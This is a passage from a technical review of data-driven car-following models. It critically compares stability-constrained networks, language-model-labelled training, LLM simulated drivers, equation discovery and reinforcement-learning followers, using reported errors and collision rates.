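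The same paper also objects to the physics-informed loss on principle, arguing that collocation data contain no observations, so adding them does not guarantee a better model. This is true, but it also applies to the paper's own method. Far from the data, the Gaussian process reverts to the IDM, and nobody has observed whether drivers behave that way there.

### Constraints on the direction of the response

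A modeller who distrusts any particular formula can still use what nearly all of them have in common. Other things equal, a driver accelerates more when the gap is larger, and less when going faster or closing in. Wang and colleagues write this as conditions on the slopes of the model, where A_v, A_s and A_Δv are again the changes in acceleration per unit of speed, gap and closing speed:

A_v < 0, A_s > 0 and A_Δv < 0

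A model that meets these monotonicity conditions in every state is also locally stable, which means that a single follower returns to its steady gap after a small disturbance. Local stability is a weaker condition, since it requires only that A_s is positive and A_v + A_Δv is negative, and only in steady following.

To train a network to meet these conditions, Wang and colleagues calculate the three slopes at each training state and add a penalty for any slope with the wrong sign. Their network learns from a language model, but the penalty needs no labels and would work on any invented state. Like the formula loss, the penalty discourages violations without ruling them out. A modeller can rule out wrong signs in every state by reversing the signs of speed and closing speed at the input, allowing no negative weights between units, and using units whose output never falls as their input rises.

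Monotonicity rules out one failure from the earlier comparison, in which the network accelerated when the gap was too short. It also sets a minimum response in situations missing from the training data. If the network brakes at 3 m/s² when closing at 5 m/s from 20 m away, it must brake at least as hard when closing at 12 m/s from the same distance at the same speed. But monotonicity doesn't determine how much harder the network brakes, so this minimum can be too low. Avoiding a collision in the second case takes 3.6 m/s². The linear follower with k₁ = 0.02 and k₂ = 0.2 hit a leader that braked at 6 m/s², even though all three of its slopes had the right sign.

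The string-stability condition given earlier restricts the size of the derivatives by requiring A_v² − 2 × A_s + 2 × A_v × A_Δv to be positive in steady following. To turn it into a penalty, Wang and colleagues search for the network's steady states, the combinations of speed and gap at which it outputs zero acceleration. They calculate the expression at each steady state and penalise the lowest value if it is negative. The search works properly only if the network is already monotonic, since otherwise one speed can have several steady gaps.

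This condition can conflict with the formula. For the IDM driver in the earlier example, steady at 20 m/s with a gap of 24.6 m, the slopes are A_v = −0.082, A_s = 0.048 and A_Δv = −0.49. The string-stability expression comes to about −0.009, so a line of these drivers slightly amplifies disturbances. Training a network to match this IDM while penalising string instability therefore gives it conflicting objectives. For modelling human drivers, the IDM is probably more realistic than the stability condition, because real traffic forms stop-and-go waves.

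### Errors that come with the theory

A network trained on a formula's output also learns the formula's mistakes. In the usual form of the IDM, the desired gap becomes negative when the leader pulls away quickly, and because the formula squares this gap, the negative value still produces braking. At 20 m/s, 30 m behind a leader travelling at 30 m/s, the driver in the earlier example would brake at 3.3 m/s². Setting the speed-dependent part of the desired gap to zero whenever it is negative corrects this and gives an acceleration of about 0.6 m/s². The version that Mo and colleagues print doesn't include this correction. This rarely matters in ordinary traffic, because few leaders are that much faster, but collocation states drawn from the whole range of possibilities can easily include such cases.

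Other formulas can produce collisions. In *Evaluating Parametric Car-Following Models in Naturalistic Congestion*, Hou, Kusari and Lin (2024) simulated five classical formulas behind real leaders in motorway congestion near Ann Arbor, Michigan, using 60 recordings of one car following another, about two hours in total. The IDM, the Gipps model and an extension of the IDM for adaptive cruise control caused no collisions. The optimal velocity model and a variant that adds a response to relative speed both hit the leader in two of the 60 recordings, even though the researchers had added an extra safety distance to both models.

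Hou and colleagues suggest this is because neither model has a firm minimum distance. The optimal velocity model brakes in proportion to the difference between the actual and target speeds, with a calibrated factor of 0.83 per second. A car at 5 m/s therefore travels about 6 m (5 / 0.83) before stopping, even if its target speed is zero. It brakes no harder if the leader is only 3 m away, whereas the IDM's braking term would grow steeply. Mo and colleagues combined their networks with both the optimal velocity model and the IDM.

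Calibrating on congestion data also made formulas worse in ways that the fit did not show. For the variant with relative speed, an earlier study had put the response at 0.2 m/s² for each 1 m/s of relative speed. On the congestion data it fell to 0.001, the lowest value the search allowed. Hou and colleagues suspect that relative speeds in a jam vary too little for this term to matter there, and that it would matter in a fast approach to the end of a queue, which their data hardly contain. A network trained on labels from this formula would learn to ignore closing speed in such approaches, where the formula was needed to make up for missing data.

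Calibrating the IDM on the same data gave a time headway of 2.05 s, compared with 0.97 s in earlier work on faster traffic. At 30 m/s, these values imply desired gaps of 66 m and 33 m.

All five formulas also missed some of what people do in a jam. Drivers took their foot off the accelerator and coasted, or let an automatic car creep forward at walking pace. When they began following a new leader too closely, they often kept their speed instead of braking to open the gap, and sometimes had to brake hard a moment later. One driver stopped 3.5 m behind the leader, and later in the same jam stopped little more than 0.5 m behind. After calibration the five formulas behaved much alike, so choosing a different one or averaging several would not reproduce these habits.

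A plain network could learn such habits from the recordings, but applying a formula loss across all states would partly undo that learning. This is a reason to place collocation states mainly in the cells that the coverage audit found empty. Those cells have no recorded data to learn from, and braking somewhat too early or too hard is a tolerable error there.

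## Taking driving knowledge from language models and discovered equations

A formula calibrated on recordings of a narrow range of driving can give poor labels for states outside that range. The labels could instead come from a large language model, whose training text includes traffic regulations and driving manuals, or from a better formula found by computer search.

### Training a small network on a language model's answers

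The cross-dataset comparison described earlier comes from a 2025 study in which Wang and colleagues were mainly testing a method of their own, KIDL (knowledge-informed deep learning). It is a form of knowledge distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce the outputs of a large one. The method works as follows:

1. Draw 10,000 combinations of speed, gap and closing speed at random.
2. Describe each one in a prompt and ask DeepSeek V2.5, a language model from 2024, for the follower's acceleration. The prompt asks for human-like driving that stays safe and within physical limits, and for step-by-step reasoning.
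3. Ask each question five times and keep the most frequent answer.
4. Train a small network on these answers with the usual squared error, plus the monotonicity and string-stability penalties described in the previous section.

Asking the language model five times helps because its answers vary. In one example, four of the five answers were to accelerate at 1 m/s². In the fifth, the language model miscalculated the time to collision and answered that the car should brake at 5 m/s². A majority vote discards an occasional error like this, but it can't correct a mistake that the language model makes most of the time.

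The small network also makes simulation practical. Simulating 100 cars for an hour at ten steps per second takes 3.6 million decisions, far too many to put to a language model one by one. For the same reason, Wang and colleagues tested DeepSeek itself on only 25 trajectories of 15 seconds from Interstate 80. DeepSeek's gap error was 4.1 m, compared with 4.2 m for a network trained on its majority answers and 3.8 m for the full method.

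No version of KIDL caused a collision in the main test, which used the Interstate 80, US 101 and highD data. The table uses the same aggregated error as before.

| Model | Aggregated error | Relative to local IDM fits |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on all 50,000 raw answers | 6.37 m | 1.20 |
| One random answer per state | 6.33 m | 1.19 |
| Majority answer | 6.29 m | 1.18 |
| Majority answer and monotonicity | 5.83 m | 1.10 |
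| Full KIDL, with string stability | 5.59 m | 1.05 |
| Best transferred IDM (fitted to Interstate 80) | 6.22 m | 1.17 |

On US 101 and highD, the full version's error was within 1% of that of an IDM fitted to the dataset being tested. On Interstate 80, its error was 14% larger than the fitted IDM's.

### Where the improvement comes from

Without the penalties, the network trained on majority answers was slightly less accurate than the best IDM. The penalties therefore account for KIDL's whole advantage over the IDM, and they can be used without a language model. A network trained on recordings with the same penalties would show how much the language model adds, but the study doesn't include one.

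The absence of collisions is better evidence for the language model's labels. Even the network trained on raw answers had no collisions, while the plain networks trained on recordings had 127 to 249 in the same tests. But the choice of states may matter as much as the source of the labels. If Wang and colleagues drew speed and gap independently, as their description suggests, about 6% of their states put the follower less than 10 m behind the leader at more than 25 m/s. Few recordings contain many such states. Labelling the same 10,000 states with an IDM would take a fraction of a second and would separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the states.

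Wang and colleagues describe KIDL as independent of specific traffic datasets, but that claim is too strong. They drew each variable in the training states from a truncated normal distribution, and they chose these distributions after examining the data in Interstate 80, US 101 and highD, the three datasets used for testing. They copied no recorded states, but they matched the range of the training states to the test traffic. Every competing model was fitted to only one of the three datasets, so an IDM fitted to all three together would have been a fairer comparison.

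The penalty weights raise a similar problem. Wang and colleagues chose them by grid search, which tries many combinations and keeps the best, but they don't say which data they used to compare the combinations. If they used the test trajectories, the error of 5.59 m is too low, and if they used the validation trajectories, the weights are still tuned to the same three sets of roads. The search also set the penalty on the response to speed to zero, so nothing in the training discourages the network from accelerating more the faster it goes. A test on a fourth dataset, with all the settings fixed beforehand, would answer both objections.

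The sampling limits matter more for emergencies. Speeds run from 0 to 40 m/s and gaps from 0.1 to 100 m, but closing speeds stop at 5 m/s. Behind a stationary vehicle, the closing speed equals the follower's own speed, so the training states include no approach to a standing queue at more than 18 km/h. If a leader brakes at 6 m/s² and the follower has not yet reacted, the closing speed passes 5 m/s after 0.8 seconds. Above that closing speed, the network extrapolates, just like one trained on recordings. Sampling higher closing speeds would be easy, since the language model will answer for any state, but the published results don't show how good those answers would be.

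Wang and colleagues also gave up some realism for stability. Without the string-stability penalty, their network was string unstable in every steady state. As they raised the penalty's weight, the simulation error fell to a minimum at 0.6 and then rose. The network was still unstable at 0.6, so they chose 0.9, a trade-off they acknowledge. A weight of 0.6 looks better for modelling human drivers, whose traffic is often string unstable.

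The method also worked with other language models from 2024. Labels from GPT-4o gave the lowest error, followed closely by those from DeepSeek V2.5, and labels from the smaller GPT-4o-mini gave the highest. Newer models should make fewer arithmetic mistakes, but that would not necessarily make their answers more like human driving.

### Language models as simulated drivers

*GenFollower* uses the language model instead of the small network to control the following car. Every half second, the model receives a prompt listing the last four seconds of speeds and gaps, and predicts the follower's next speed. The table gives results for 100 Waymo events of 15 seconds each, with gap errors converted to metres.

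| Driver | Gap error | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.5 m | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 m | 8% |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned on 50 examples | 4.7 m | 6% |
| Plain network | 3.8 m | 30% |
| LSTM | 4.0 m | 2% |
| IDM | 6.1 m | 0% |

GPT-4 matched recorded drivers more closely than the IDM did, without having trained on any of the recordings. But its prompt includes safety rules that the follower must go slower than the leader when the gap is below 2.5 m and stop when it is below 1 m. Any model with these rules added would crash less often, so comparing the collision rates isn't fair. The sample is also small, with 100 events totalling 25 minutes of driving. GPT-4 had no collisions, but its true collision rate could still be as high as about 3%, the same as the LSTM's.

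GPT-4 is also prompted to explain each answer, which *GenFollower* presents as an advantage over ordinary networks. In the published example, the leader is half a metre per second faster than the follower, and the gap has grown from 9.1 to 11.8 m. GPT-4's explanation wrongly describes the follower as "slowly closing the gap", though its answer, to speed up a little, was reasonable. A modeller therefore can't rely on the explanations to find out why the simulated driver did something.

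*General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior* (Mohammad, Mooi and Zgonnikov, 2026) compares language models with people more closely. It uses a simple merging task in which two cars approach a point where their lanes join, and neither has right of way. Pairs of people had already done the task in a driving simulator, with 11 combinations of starting speeds and positions. Mohammad and colleagues replaced both drivers with copies of the same language model, either OpenAI's o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and ran each combination ten times. Once a second, the model returned a plan of accelerations for the next four seconds, and the simulation carried out the first second of it.

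| | People | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 2.8% | 0% | 25.5% |
| Average gap at the merge | 3.9 m | 9.3 m | 3.8 m |
| Both drivers clearly changed speed | 53% | 95% | 43% |
| Effect of being the faster car | Less likely to go first | No clear effect | More likely to go first |

The last row compares cases with the same projected lead at the merge point, so the faster car starts further back. Both language models reproduced the simpler pattern that the car with the larger projected lead tends to go first, but neither reacted to the speed difference as people did. Gemini matched the human average gap almost exactly but crashed nine times as often, another case where matching an average did not mean driving safely.

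The models' behaviour also depended on the wording of the prompt, and the effect differed between models. When Mohammad and colleagues removed the reminder of its previous plan from o3's prompt, o3 began to respond to speed differences as people do. The same change made Gemini less humanlike in two other respects. Removing the instruction to drive like a human cut Gemini's collisions from 25% to 15%. A prompt that works for one model therefore doesn't show what will work for another, and each new model has to be compared with human data again.

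This evidence about KIDL's labels is indirect, because merging involves a negotiation that car-following does not and both models date from the first half of 2025. But a follower coming up behind a slow vehicle also has to judge a speed difference. Before using a language model's labels for unrecorded states, a modeller can test it on recorded ones by holding speed and gap fixed and checking whether the braking in its labels increases with closing speed about as much as the drivers' braking did.

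### Searching for the equation itself

Calibration adjusts only the parameters of a formula, while symbolic regression also searches for its form. A program builds candidate formulas by combining the inputs with arithmetic and a few standard functions, fits the coefficients of each one, and keeps those that are accurate and short. The resulting formula has as few parameters as the IDM, and anyone can calculate its output for driving situations that are not in the data.

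Abassi, Bouazzouni and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, searched more than 10,000 forms on 4.8 million data points from Interstate 80 and US 101. They left out moments of nearly steady speed, kept 20% of the vehicles for testing, and predicted the smoothed acceleration 0.8 seconds ahead. The best two-term equation, in this report's notation, was

acceleration = −0.468 − 1.266 × tanh(Δv) + 0.194 × s / v

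The function tanh rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1 and is almost flat for inputs beyond ±2. The driver in this equation therefore responds to small differences in speed but reacts almost identically to closing speeds of 3 m/s and 12 m/s. The tanh term came first in all eight searches that Abassi and colleagues ran with different smoothing, prediction times and groups of drivers, but the second term varied.

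The equation explained 29% of the variation in acceleration, compared with 0% for always predicting the average. Among the formulas refitted to the same data for comparison, the Krauss model, the default in the SUMO simulator, explained 24%. The equation found earlier in *Discovering Car-following Dynamics from Trajectory Data through Deep Learning* (2024) explained only 0.5%.

To test transfer between sites, Abassi and colleagues fixed the form of a longer, six-term equation, fitted its coefficients to data from one motorway, and tested it on data from both motorways.

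| Fitted on | Explained on I-80 | Explained on US 101 |
|---|---|---|
| I-80 | 24.2% | 27.2% |
| US 101 | 21.3% | 29.7% |

The share the model explained fell by less than three percentage points when it was moved to the other site, in either direction. Abassi and colleagues describe this as keeping 97% to 99% of the local performance, but by their own figures it is 92% on US 101 and 88% on Interstate 80. The loss is still small, but the transfer was easy because both sites are congested Californian motorways filmed in the same year by the same programme, and data from both had already shaped the equation. On city streets, the model explained 2%.

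The equation loses little in transfer, but that doesn't make it safe to drive with. The two-term version can't brake harder than 0.468 + 1.266, or about 1.7 m/s², in any state, while the emergency stop used earlier as a test requires at least 3.6 m/s². In the earlier example of a standing queue 200 m ahead, a car at 20 m/s would at first accelerate slightly, because the long gap outweighs the closing speed. It would then brake too gently and hit the queue at about 11 m/s. Abassi and colleagues fitted the equation to traffic with a median speed of 7.7 m/s, where such approaches hardly occur.

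Simulations by Abassi and colleagues also support this. In 30-second runs behind recorded lead cars, the two-term equation crashed 3.5% of the time. An extended version, with extra terms for driving style and time to collision, explained more of the variation but crashed in 44.5% of runs, more often than a car that never changed its speed (34%). Abassi and colleagues blame the training target, since an equation that predicts acceleration 0.8 seconds ahead is not meant to control a car now. But the two-term equation had the same target, so this can't be the full explanation. A rule that forces braking of at least 2 m/s² when a collision is less than 1.5 seconds away reduced the crash rate to 2.5%.

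With that rule, the extended equation had a speed error of 5.3 m/s after 30 seconds, compared with 9.2 m/s for the IDM. An error of 9 m/s is implausibly large for the IDM in traffic this slow. Abassi and colleagues had fitted the IDM to single accelerations, and three of its five parameters ended at the limits of the search.

### An equation found by an AI agent

The Adaptive Equilibrium Response Model, published in 2026 in *Agentic discovery of interpretable car-following law from multi-source trajectory data*, came from a broader search. An agent built on the language model GPT-5.6 received seven classical formulas, including the IDM, along with reports of the situations in which the current best candidate did badly. It proposed new formulas, while a second program evolved others by recombining expressions. Candidates had to drive in closed-loop simulation on US 101, highD and exiD, a dataset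 of motorway entries and exits. Any that crashed in more than 5% of validation events on any dataset, or failed basic checks on their physics, dropped out. After 16 rounds, the winner was

acceleration = λ × (V − v) − k × (v / s) × (1 + s₀ / s) × Δv

V = v₀ × (s − s₀) / (s − s₀ + v₀ × T)

s₀, v₀ and T have the same meanings as in the IDM. V is the speed that suits the current gap. It is zero at the standstill gap s₀ and approaches v₀ on an open road. λ sets how quickly the driver adjusts to V. The other term, scaled by k, is the response to closing speed, and it is stronger at high speeds and short gaps.

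Unlike the two-term NOVA equation, this one has a built-in protection against collisions. With the closing-speed term alone, the follower's speed is always proportional to

sᵏ × exp(−k × s₀ / s)

which falls to zero as the gap does. If the gap is too short for the speed, the other term adds further braking. Without reaction delays or limits on the tyres, the car therefore can't hit its leader. With parameters fitted to recordings from Shanghai, a car at 20 m/s brakes at 0.7 m/s² when it is 200 m from a standing queue. At 100 m and the same speed it brakes at 2.5 m/s², the same as the IDM in the earlier example.

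The study tested the equation on three datasets not used in the search, and fitted its parameters in two ways. The table lists the equation's gap errors beside those of the best of the eleven rival formulas in each case.

| Recordings | Refitted to each trajectory | Best rival | One set for the whole dataset | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai | 1.41 m | 1.55 m (IDM) | 8.99 m | 8.80 m (TR-Agent) |
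| NGSIM I-80 | 1.27 m | 1.37 m (Gipps) | 4.80 m | 5.16 m (IDM) |
| Waymo | 0.52 m | 0.67 m (Gipps) | 5.37 m | 5.17 m (Gipps) |

The headline improvements of 8% to 22% come from the first method, which fits five parameters to a trajectory and then measures the error on that same trajectory. This shows how flexibly the equation can fit a recorded drive. A simulation of new drivers has no trajectories to fit, so only the results with shared parameters indicate how well the equation predicts. With shared parameters, the new equation had the lowest error on one of the three datasets, and its error was lower than the IDM's by 0.6% in Shanghai, 7% on Interstate 80 and 4% on Waymo.

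Sharing parameters across drivers made the new equation's error four to ten times larger. Differences between drivers, or between one driver's trips, therefore matter far more than which of the better formulas is used. A modeller with limited time would probably gain more from the methods for adapting to individual drivers than from another search for equations.

Choosing a formula by how well it fits the data can also favour one that is worse in emergencies. TR-Agent's formula, which performed best in Shanghai, is a version of the IDM that another AI agent had modified. Its braking can't exceed twice its maximum-acceleration parameter. If that parameter were 1.5 m/s², the limit would be 3 m/s², too little for the emergency stop. An equation from SR-LLM, an earlier search system, includes neither the gap nor the leader's speed. With shared parameters, its gap error in Shanghai was 268 m.

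The physical checks in the search seem to guard against such results. Without them, the same procedure produced an equation that becomes infinite when both cars travel at the same speed. Even when this equation was refitted to each trajectory, its gap error on Interstate 80 was 8.8 m. Removing either the agent or the evolutionary search raised the error from 1.3 to about 4.5 m. But each of these variants yielded only one equation, so luck may explain part of the difference.

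Even the shared parameters came from the dataset being tested, so the results do not show that parameters transfer, and the fitted values suggest that they would not transfer well. For a car at 20 m/s, 30 m behind a leader at 15 m/s, the same equation gives a deceleration of 2.8 m/s² with the Shanghai parameters, 5.2 m/s² with the Waymo parameters and 6.2 m/s² with the Interstate 80 parameters. Using the equation on a new road therefore still requires recordings of similar traffic.

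## Learning by trial in simulation instead of copying

Most of the training methods described so far need a correct acceleration for every training state, whether from a recorded driver, a formula or a language model. Reinforcement learning replaces these labels with a reward function. The network drives in simulation, the reward function scores the result, and training changes the network so that its driving scores higher. The simulation still has to include lead vehicles for the network to follow.

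### How the training works

Several car-following studies use an algorithm called deep deterministic policy gradient, which trains two networks. The actor turns the state into an acceleration, and is the part that modellers keep after training. The critic estimates how much reward will follow from a given acceleration in a given state. Training repeats these steps:

1. The actor chooses an acceleration, and the program adds random noise so that the follower also tries other actions.
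2. The simulation moves both vehicles and calculates the reward.
3. The program stores the state, the acceleration, the reward and the next state in a memory.
4. The critic trains on random samples from this memory. Its target is the reward plus γ times its own estimate for the next state.
5. The actor shifts its output towards accelerations that the critic rates more highly.

The discount factor γ sets how far ahead the network plans. At ten steps per second, a crash three seconds away counts for 4% of its full penalty if γ is 0.9, 21% if it is 0.95 and 74% if it is 0.99. Car-following studies have used all three values. If γ is low, the reward should penalise danger well before a crash.

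A network that follows too closely in simulation soon ends up at short gaps and learns from the consequences, so covariate shift is much less of a problem than in cloning. Training also discourages copying past accelerations, because a follower that only repeats its last action gets little reward. But the simulated follower can learn only from the leaders it encounters, so if none of them brakes hard, hard braking is still missing from its training.

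### A reward for matching recorded drivers

*Human-Like Autonomous Car-Following Model with Deep Reinforcement Learning* presents itself as the first study to model car-following this way. It tried rewards for matching the recorded gap and the recorded speed, and speed worked better:

reward = −log(|simulated speed − recorded speed| / recorded speed)

(The paper's formula lacks the minus sign, so it would reward the largest errors.) The reward still depends on what the recorded driver did, so this model is closer to one trained on a trajectory loss than to one that learns from leaders alone. Because of the logarithm, cutting the error from 2% to 0.2% raises the reward as much as cutting it from 20% to 2%, although the first improvement hardly matters.

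The study also tested each driver's model on that driver's own recordings, using 70 car-following periods for training and 30 for testing. The 20 drivers supplied nearly 14 hours of data. The best version, which received one second of history, had a gap error of 18% and a speed error of 5%. The IDM, a feedforward network trained by behavior cloning and a recurrent network all did worse. The recurrent network is the most informative comparison because its loss also compared simulated gaps with recorded ones.

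The comparison somewhat favours reinforcement learning because the study used test data to select the model. For each driver, it ran 60 rounds of training and kept the model with the smallest sum of training and test errors. It also limited acceleration and braking to 3 m/s², although one recorded driver had braked at 3.65 m/s². The paper leaves safety to a separate collision-avoidance system.

### Leaders that move at random

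Hart, Okhrin and Treiber (2021), in *Formulation and validation of a car-following model based on deep reinforcement learning*, criticise earlier models of this kind for limiting the brakes and for testing on traffic similar to the training data. Their own follower can brake at up to 9 m/s², and its leaders come from a random process:

new leader speed = v + 0.132 × (7.5 − v) × Δt + 3.85 × √Δt × z

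Here v is the leader's current speed in m/s, and z is drawn at each step from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The middle term pulls the speed back towards 7.5 m/s. The program then limits the result to between 0 and 16.6 m/s, so leaders sometimes stand still for a while.

With these values and steps of 0.1 s, the formula typically changes the leader's speed by 1.2 m/s in a single step, an acceleration of 12 m/s², and by 3 to 4 m/s over a whole second. Hart and colleagues say that the values reflect how real leaders move, but no real leader drives so erratically. This erratic motion may be why the training works. The follower reached its best average reward after about 8,900 runs of 50 seconds, or 124 hours of driving.

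The reward has three parts:

- a penalty of up to 1 when the closing speed squared, divided by the gap, exceeds a comfortable 2 m/s²;
- a bonus of up to 0.5, highest at a gap of 2 m plus 1.5 seconds of travel;
- a penalty of 0.004 × (jerk / 2)², where jerk is the rate at which the acceleration changes.

The jerk penalty discourages abrupt braking. Going from no braking to 5 m/s² in one step gives a penalty of 2.5, but spreading the change over a second reduces the total to 0.25. None of the three parts refers to what a recorded driver did.

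In the emergency test, the leader braked at 9 m/s² to a full stop. The follower, travelling at no more than 15 m/s, stopped safely with a maximum deceleration of about 5 m/s². No crashes occurred in any of the tests, and disturbances shrank along a line of five followers. These are good results for city speeds, but the leaders never exceeded 60 km/h, so the tests provide little evidence about motorway driving. The simulated car also carried out each command instantly.

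The follow-up paper, *Towards robust car-following based on deep reinforcement learning* (2024), found that training on real driving data can produce models that collide in safety-critical situations. The model trained on random processes had no accidents, even when the leader braked fully. Hart (2025), in *Robustness of reinforcement learning based autonomous driving technologies*, adds that artificial training environments have the same weakness if they resemble natural driving too closely, because critical situations are rare there too.

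According to the 2024 paper, conventional rewards can also encourage a follower to approach the car ahead aggressively. The reward in *Safe, Efficient, and Comfortable Velocity Control based on Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) may have this effect. Its headway term peaks at about 0.65 for a headway of 1.3 s but falls below 0.005 at 5 s. A follower that has fallen behind earns almost nothing from this term until it catches up, so it has an incentive to close the gap quickly. Hart and colleagues avoid this with a gap bonus that falls slowly at long distances.

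### Are constant-speed leaders enough?

Zhou and colleagues seem to have reached the opposite conclusion in their 2024 study of stop-and-go traffic. They found that a controller trained by reinforcement learning only behind leaders at constant speed could generalise to different traffic conditions. Training behind stop-and-go leaders made it harder to converge on the best policy. If constant-speed leaders are enough, it is surprising that a model trained behind real leaders can be unsafe.

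Exploration explains much of the positive result. Behind a leader at constant speed, a recorded driver settles into a steady speed and gap, and the data become uninformative, which is the identifiability problem. A follower that learns by trial takes longer to settle because it may start too fast or too close, and the noise in its actions pushes it into other gaps and closing speeds. This gives it varied experience even behind a steady leader, whereas cloning depends on changes in the leader's speed for that variety.

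Exploration has limits, however, because a follower has many near misses at first but fewer as it improves, and new experience gradually replaces the old in its memory. The memory in *Human-Like Autonomous Car-Following Model with Deep Reinforcement Learning* held 10,000 steps, or about 17 minutes of driving. Hart and colleagues used a memory ten times as large, and their lead vehicles kept creating new emergencies.

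What a constant-speed leader cannot teach is that a leader who has slowed down may keep slowing down. Suppose a follower has learned to brake just hard enough to avoid contact if the leader holds its speed, at a rate of

Δv² / (2 × s)

This rule never fails behind the leaders it was trained on. But if the follower is travelling at 20 m/s, 22 m behind a leader that brakes at 6 m/s², it is braking at only 0.9 m/s² one second after the leader starts to brake. It hits the leader at about 3.2 seconds, going nearly 8 m/s faster than the leader, even if its brakes can deliver 9 m/s². A follower that brakes at twice the rate, Δv² / s, narrowly avoids the collision if it reacts without delay.

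The reward therefore matters as much as the leader. Training behind constant-speed leaders produces a follower with no safety margin if the reward favours the gentlest braking that works, but the same leaders may be enough if it rewards a generous gap or penalises high closing speeds early. The safety penalty used by Hart and colleagues contains the doubled value, though their paper calls it the minimum deceleration needed.

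A follower limited to braking at 3 m/s² fails the earlier emergency-stop test no matter which lead vehicles it followed in training, so the braking limit alone can decide the outcome. Fairly comparing the effects of different training leaders requires giving every model the same reward and the same braking limit.

The two findings also concern different tests, so I don't think they contradict each other. A model may generalise to other traffic conditions and still crash when its leader brakes at 9 m/s². Training with constant-speed leaders can be enough for a model to learn to follow in ordinary traffic, but it gives little reason to trust the model in an emergency.

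### A good driver is not necessarily a human one

The strongest objection to this approach is that a reward for safety and comfort produces a model that drives better than many real people do. Zhu and colleagues trained a model on 1,341 events from Interstate 80, with a reward for safety, efficiency and comfort. The minimum time to collision fell below five seconds in 8% of the events with their model, compared with 35% for the recorded drivers. That is a good result for an automated car, but a model of the people on Interstate 80 should also reproduce their close approaches, and this one leaves out about three quarters of them.

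When Hart and colleagues put their simulated followers behind a real leader recorded in Naples, the first three drove more comfortably than the three people who had followed that leader, accelerating and braking less. They take this as support for using a reward instead of recorded trajectories. But a simulation full of such drivers would damp out the stop-and-go waves that real traffic produces.

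Formulas can also produce driving that is too smooth. *Beyond Simulated Drivers* (2023) found that 97% of the accelerations from a randomised IDM with default parameters were within 1 m/s² of zero, compared with 37% of real ones. The distribution of real accelerations also had secondary peaks at 3 to 4 m/s², for both speeding up and braking. An automated vehicle tested among such smooth simulated drivers would rarely face sudden braking.

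The reward's parameters can be taken from a real driver. Hart and colleagues calibrated the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) to a driver from the Naples recordings and used the resulting headway, minimum gap and other values in their reward. The follower then trained only behind leaders with randomly generated motion, yet it matched that driver's gaps slightly better than the IDM did, with a squared error of 389 against 418. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one driver, and parameters such as comfortable deceleration don't capture inattention.

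### Inferring the reward from drivers

The reward can also be learned from the recordings. *Conditional Prediction by Simulation for Automated Driving* (2025) describes writing a reward that captures what real drivers want as tedious and time-consuming. Inverse reinforcement learning instead searches for a reward that would explain the recorded behaviour. A common version assumes that a trajectory's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. A trajectory with a total reward 2 points lower than another's is then about seven times less likely, but still possible, so the method allows for imperfect driving.

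Adversarial imitation alternately trains a simulated driver and a second model, called the discriminator. The discriminator learns to tell the simulated driver's pairs of states and accelerations from recorded ones, and the driver earns more reward the more its pairs look recorded to the discriminator. *Imitating Driver Behavior with Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) applied this method to motorway driving, where the resulting driver model did better than rule-based controllers and models trained by maximum likelihood.

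A later study of NGSIM drivers, *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020), found that among the learned models, only the adversarial ones stayed on the road for long stretches. One of them collided about as often as the IDM combined with a lane-changing rule. The IDM itself should not collide, so the similar collision rates may reflect the simulation more than either model.

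*Modeling Car-Following Behaviors and Driving Styles with Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to nearly 1,000 car-following periods from 42 drivers in two Chinese cities. The model's gap error was 19.4% and its speed error 5.6%, both lower than those of the IDM and a recurrent network. It also reproduced the difference between two driving styles more closely. The drivers were all men, with an average age of 40, so the sample is narrow for its size.

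Adversarial imitation works well against drift, because a follower that strays from the recorded states loses reward and learns to return. It helps little with situations missing from the recordings. If no recorded leader brakes at 6 m/s², the discriminator has no human response to compare with the follower's. It may learn that the whole situation looks artificial, but not whether a person would have braked at 4 or 7 m/s². Inferring a reward from the recordings has the same problem, since many rewards can explain calm driving equally well.

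A more recent attempt uses group-relative policy optimisation, a method from language-model training that scores each action against a group average and favours those that do better. Liu and He's *Modeling Human-Like Car-Following Behavior* applied it with a reward for matching recorded speed and a penalty of 1,000 for a collision. They tested it on 999 events from Interstate 80 and 354 from trucks in China. The table converts their squared errors to metres and metres per second.

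| Recordings | Model | Gap error | Speed error | Jerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NGSIM | Group-relative | 5.1 m | 1.0 m/s | 16.1 |
| NGSIM | Adversarial imitation | 5.2 m | 1.6 m/s | 18.5 |
| NGSIM | IDM | 5.5 m | 1.4 m/s | 0.06 |
| Chinese trucks | Group-relative | 5.8 m | 1.6 m/s | 22.2 |
| Chinese trucks | Adversarial imitation | 8.0 m | 2.4 m/s | 50.9 |
| Chinese trucks | IDM | 6.9 m | 1.1 m/s | 0.02 |

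The new method had the smallest gap error on both datasets, although its lead over adversarial imitation on NGSIM is tiny. The IDM matched the trucks' speeds better. The jerk is less plausible for a human driver. If it is in m/s³, a value of 16 means the acceleration changes by about 1.6 m/s² every tenth of a second. A follower can evidently stay close to a recorded trajectory while accelerating and braking in a way no driver would. Liu and He also found no safety advantage, and suggest adding jerk and time to collision to the reward.

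Their tests don't establish how well the method generalises. They split each dataset at random, so the training and test events came from the same traffic, and they excluded speeds below 10 km/h, which removes every stop. Using data from two countries makes the results broader, but the study did not report training on one country's data and testing on the other's.

Another compromise is to mix simulated and human experience. Li and Okhrin (2021), in *Modified DDPG car-following model with a real-world human driving experience*, train a follower in the CARLA simulator, then continue training with a second memory filled from real driving. They keep the simulation running because a critic trained only on fixed recordings must estimate the value of actions that nobody took. It might overrate accelerating towards a slow leader, with no simulated crash to correct the error. But they aim to extract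 "good" behaviour from people and do better than the recorded drivers, which again moves away from modelling those drivers.

Safety limits can also be added to imitation. *Safe Imitation Learning on Real-Life Highway Data for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2021) found that a constrained network generally did better than a cloned one in artificial car-following scenarios and completed routes the clone could not. The constrained network still violated its safety constraints in some cases.

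### Which purposes need a human-like driver

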